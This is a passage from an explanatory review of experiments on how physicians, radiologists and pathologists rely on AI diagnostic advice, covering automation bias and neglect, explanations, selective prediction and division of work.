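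In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a program that searches medical texts and uses a large language model to answer from the passages it finds. Forty-six skin doctors each took 16 multiple-choice questions (736 decisions in total). They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

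The physicians corrected 64.3% of their errors when CORA was right and kept 64.6% of their correct answers when it was wrong. When CORA was wrong, physicians who saw no support for its answer in the citations kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%), but those who thought at least one citation supported it did so in only 8 of 23 (34.8%).

Chanda and colleagues describe this as a safety risk, because a citation can be about the right disease without proving the answer. The groups are small, though, and the physicians rated the citations themselves after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who were already wavering may have been more inclined to find support in the citations.

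Giving more weight to a supported answer was also reasonable. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. Because a supporting citation is such a reliable sign that the answer is right, it will mislead people in the few cases where the answer is wrong.

Overall, the physicians gave CORA too little weight. In 171 decisions they started out wrong and CORA was right, and in 48 they started out right and CORA was wrong. They ended up with the correct answer in 141 of these 219 decisions. They would have got 171 right by always copying CORA.

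### Trusting too much, or trusting at the wrong moments

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two ways of losing accuracy that the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not distinguish. They define a person's reliance level as how often they follow the AI when the two disagree. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both opinions, and picks the one more likely to be right.

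Two readers could each disagree with an assistant on 20 slides, of which the assistant is right on eight, and each follow its advice eight times. If one follows it on exactly the eight slides it has right, that reader gets all 20 correct, while a reader who follows it on eight slides chosen at random gets about ten correct. They have the same reliance level, so neither trusts the assistant more, but the first is better at telling its good advice from its bad.

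To measure each kind of loss, Guo, Wu and colleagues add a constrained ideal, which follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did but on the best-chosen cases. The reliance loss is the gap between the unconstrained and the constrained ideal, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained ideal and the real person, and it comes from following the AI on the wrong cases.

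Guo, Wu and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school entrance test with an AI's help. Explanations had raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much like the Stanford pattern, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. In the reanalysis, participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on. The main analysis probably overstates what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, because it fits the ideal to the same answers used to score it, but a coarser version that guards against this led to the same conclusions.

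If the Stanford readers mainly lost discrimination, as the signal-detection estimate suggests, telling pathologists to trust the assistant less would prevent some errors but cause nearly as many others. They would gain more from knowing which slides the assistant was likely to get wrong.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

The best evidence on how experts weigh AI advice comes from a much larger experiment, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of its four authors, had also worked on the Stanford experiment. The team varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Radiologists reported the probability of each abnormality on a slider, so the team could measure how much the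 advice changed their estimates even when it didn't change their decisions. The team compared those estimates with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

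To explain this, the team fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(evidence from the AI) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

A perfect Bayesian would give the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d) a weight of 1 each, counting only what the AI adds to what the radiologist has already seen. Agarwal and colleagues estimated these weights from the 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without AI. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. The team calls this "automation neglect" and reserves "automation bias" for the reverse, b greater than d. This definition covers only the weights, unlike Mosier and Skitka's, which includes how carefully someone examines the evidence.

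With these weights, the reader who was 80% sure of HCC would still be about 69% sure after the assistant answered CC, instead of 43%, and would keep the diagnosis.

Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI's predictions sometimes did harm, because adjusting an estimate too little in the right direction still brings it closer to the truth. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow leads both a radiologist and the AI to put the chance of an abnormality at about 30%. If the abnormality is rare, 30% is higher than usual, so the radiologist may take the AI's prediction as new evidence and raise the estimate, counting the shadow twice. When the AI's prediction lay between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas a perfect Bayesian would have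 lowered them. According to the model, neglecting the overlap moved radiologists' estimates in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases seeing the AI's prediction made them less accurate.

Overlooking the overlap is the same mistake that would account for the Stanford pathologists' excess errors, but the weights look very different. In the signal-detection model with shared difficulty, a reader with the radiologists' weights would score about 74% when the assistant was wrong, not 57%. Differences between the experiments could explain why the pathologists moved further toward the advice. Some of them were working outside their specialty or still in training, and all had to consult the assistant on every assisted slide.

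The radiologists also knew much more about their tool. Before starting, they saw figures on its accuracy, a comparison with other radiologists and 50 example cases, and had to pass a comprehension test. They still misjudged how much weight the predictions deserved, which weakens the idea that the Stanford readers would have used the advice well if they had been told how accurate it was. This misjudgment led Agarwal and colleagues to consider dividing cases between AI and doctors instead of combining their opinions.

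The radiologists' results also varied widely around the average, and 48% of them did improve with AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the same 227 radiologists and found that, among those who were equally accurate, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy improved more with AI. Bayes' rule would predict this, because a reader who misjudges their own accuracy will change their answer on the wrong cases even if they know exactly how good the assistant is. The association is modest, at about half a percentage point of extra improvement for each standard deviation of better calibration, and it is not statistically significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses.

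## Who is misled, and what reduces the harm

As one would expect, later experiments mostly suggest that a specialist with a firm opinion is harder to mislead than a trainee. The Stanford experiment was too small to test this.

### Experience

Kiani and colleagues report that wrong advice lowered accuracy at every level of experience, but it may have hurt some groups much more than others. Each reader received wrong advice on about 13 slides, so a group of three supplied about 38 such readings. With so few readings, chance alone could make two groups differ by 20 percentage points, and one unusual reader would supply a third of a group's readings.

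The paper doesn't report each group's accuracy when the advice was wrong. The team's regression has separate terms for experience and assistance, but the methods section lists no interaction term, which would show whether assistance affected some groups more. Years of practice are also a poor guide to expertise here, since the specialists from other fields, who had practiced for 16 to 29 years, did slightly worse without assistance than the trainees.

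Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings, after seeing a category they believed an AI had suggested. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the group sizes.

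| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls aren't comparable with the Stanford result, though they look far worse. As the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, Dratsch and colleagues had no readings without AI, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms alone. Also, a guess would be right half the time in the Stanford study but less often with BI-RADS, which has more than two categories.

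The planted errors are another problem. Three in ten suggestions were wrong, about twice the Stanford assistant's error rate and, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, far above that of systems in clinical use. The high rate could have pushed the result either way, since frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious. Real programs also tend to fail on difficult images, and may show signs of doubt when they do, whereas researchers can plant an error on any image. The comparison between groups is more informative because everyone faced the same kind of wrong advice, but the most experienced group had only five people.

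*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment with nine readers, did include readings without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in a weakened artery, and on some of the brain scans the AI marked a harmless feature as one. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven when they saw the AI's false findings. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

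Experience seems to help, but how much may depend on the kind of advice. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but a pathologist can check an answer of "CC" only by making the diagnosis again. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that people use AI less well when checking is that laborious. The same review also describes an experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

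### Difficult cases and time pressure

In the Stanford study, wrong advice lowered pathologists' accuracy most on poorly differentiated tumours. In the French trial of larynx biopsies, Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues also found that errors clustered on a few hard slides. Pathologists missed an invasive cancer in 35 of 920 assisted reviews. The program had missed the cancer too in 19 of those reviews, which all involved the same six slides. Some of these slides had tissue that was crushed or cut at an awkward angle, and one had a tumour beneath a normal-looking surface.

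The program's confidence score was low on all six. The score measured the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely grades, and the pathologists saw it as a percentage labelled "high" or "low". Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that the less experienced pathologists disregarded it. Two of them accepted the program's diagnosis of normal tissue or a mild precancerous change. A head and neck specialist rejected one such answer and diagnosed a severe precancerous change instead, which was still wrong but less dangerous.

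This is weak evidence about experience, because it comes from a few readings by a few people, most of whom had also missed the cancers without assistance. Pathologists also made the opposite error almost as often. In 15 other reviews, they recorded a precancerous change even though the program had correctly identified the cancer, 12 times with high confidence.

Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI's estimates of tumour cells. They also found that a ten-second countdown increased reliance on the AI and made the errors in harmful reversals larger, but did not make those reversals more frequent.

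### Explanations

Doctors who can see why a program reached its answer may notice when the reason is bad. Jabbour and colleagues published a large test of this idea in 2023, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Half saw only the AI's predictions, and half also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the AI.

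With a reasonably accurate model, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The team also built deliberately flawed models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points from a baseline of about 73%. The heatmaps revealed the flaw by highlighting signs of age unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density, but they did not restore the lost accuracy.

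Other evidence on heatmaps is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the second gain was not significant. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants saw a heatmap before they saw the AI's diagnosis, and the heatmap significantly lowered their accuracy on images that showed an abnormality.

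The Stanford readers already had heatmaps, but these were less likely to expose a mistake than heatmaps for pneumonia. If a pneumonia model's heatmap highlights bone, that is a clue that the model isn't relying on signs of pneumonia. A Stanford reader had cropped each patch to show tumour, so the heatmap would usually highlight tumour whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

### Warnings and training

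In the RSNA press release, Dratsch proposes other safeguards: displaying the probability of each answer, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The Stanford assistant already displayed probabilities, and its wrong advice still lowered pathologists' accuracy. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a pop-up alert when confidence is low. The alert would be harder to overlook than a number but would interrupt the work.

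An alert for uncertain predictions could have helped at Stanford only if the assistant's wrong answers came with probabilities near 50%, because such an alert would miss a wrong answer given at 99%. Kiani and colleagues don't report the probabilities for the wrong answers.

Training doesn't remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language model suggestions that contained serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm. The Stanford readers had only a short tutorial, so they had more room to improve with training. But the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment had much fuller instruction and still misjudged the advice.

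### Withholding doubtful advice

A program can also withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong. Engineers call this selective prediction, and they usually estimate its benefit by assuming that doctors who get no advice perform like doctors who have no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians, again with patients in respiratory failure.

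Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with AI. One group saw all the predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions, along with the rest of the predictions. This second group first had to confirm they understood that the message meant the program was giving no opinion and they should judge for themselves. The table covers only the conditions for which the program would withhold its predictions, and nearly all of those predictions were wrong.

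| | No AI | Prediction displayed | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses, where the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, where it was absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding almost restored the accuracy of diagnosis but only partly restored the accuracy of treatment decisions. It removed the unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused but left missed treatments as common as before. Compared with no AI, the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, while the rise in missed diagnoses was not. The team preregistered diagnosis as its main outcome, but the paper puts treatment first, so readers of the main text see the less favourable result.

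Wrong AI advice can affect treatment in other settings too, even when the diagnosis is correct. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment in breast imaging, trainees who put a case in the right category despite a wrong AI estimate still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate in 19.4% of those cases.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the program didn't mention a condition, clinicians may have assumed it was absent, or paid more attention to the conditions it did mention. Such an omission can mislead more severely when nobody points it out. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers an AI had missed. They typically found 71% of them when working alone, but 39% when they had the AI's prompts.

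The experiment also gave selective prediction an advantage it would not have in a hospital. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the program hid every wrong prediction and very few correct ones. A program in clinical use would have to withhold predictions based on its own uncertainty, so it would still show wrong predictions made with high confidence.

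At Stanford, withholding the assistant's advice whenever it was wrong would have saved roughly 35 correct diagnoses and raised accuracy from 91% to about 95%. The readers' unassisted results suggest that withholding advice on all grade 3 tumours, where the assistant was least reliable, would have gained only two correct diagnoses in 880. The side effect of withholding advice might have been milder at Stanford, though, because readers had to choose between two cancers and couldn't take a lack of advice to mean that the patient had neither.

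### Recording a diagnosis first

Pathologists who write down their own diagnosis before they see the advice have to examine the case, and they notice when the advice contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends forming hypotheses before consulting an AI, but presents the benefit as unproven.

Wrong AI advice can still mislead people who record their own answer first. In the radiography study, 94 participants, 54 of them students, recorded an opinion on each set of X-rays before seeing feedback from an AI that was right on only 12 of the 21 sets. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% among the students and from 68.6% to 64.3% among the qualified radiographers. Chanda's skin doctors also answered first, and they abandoned about a third of their correct answers after wrong advice.

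Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so neither can show whether the order reduced the harm. A direct test would assign readers at random to record a diagnosis before or after seeing the same advice.

The Stanford team could easily have added this step. It would have taken a little more time on every slide and perhaps made readers less willing to change their minds. By the earlier estimates, right advice added roughly 50 correct diagnoses at Stanford and wrong advice removed roughly 35, so readers who responded less to all advice could have ended up less accurate overall.

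### Dividing the work

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the Stanford experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have argued for giving AI and doctors separate jobs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises their editorial, in which they say radiologists can't tell when to trust an AI and when to trust themselves, so combining the two opinions on every case often fails to improve on either.

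Rajpurkar and Topol propose three ways to divide work between radiologists and AI. The AI can do the first part of the job, such as summarising the patient's records, before the radiologist interprets the images. The radiologist can go first, leaving the AI to draft the report. Or the hospital can divide the cases, so that AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest. They call for pilot programs to test these arrangements in clinics.

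The best evidence that such a division can work comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. But radiologists still worked with the AI's output, so the trial tested only a partial separation.

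Full separation would give up any advantage from combining the two opinions. Kiani and colleagues believe that pathologist and assistant complement each other, though their evidence was weak. Someone would also have to decide which cases the AI can handle, and no doctor would be there to catch its confident mistakes. Handing a case back can also change how people judge it, as happened with the clinicians who missed treatments when a program deferred to them.

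Dividing the cases between the assistant and the pathologists would have lowered accuracy at Stanford. If the assistant had diagnosed all the grade 1 and 2 tumours alone and the pathologists had diagnosed the grade 3 tumours without it, together they would have been right on about 750 of 880 readings, or 85%, compared with 90% for the pathologists diagnosing every case alone. The assistant was less accurate than the pathologists even on the easier tumours. Agarwal's radiologists were in a different position, because their AI was more accurate than most of them.
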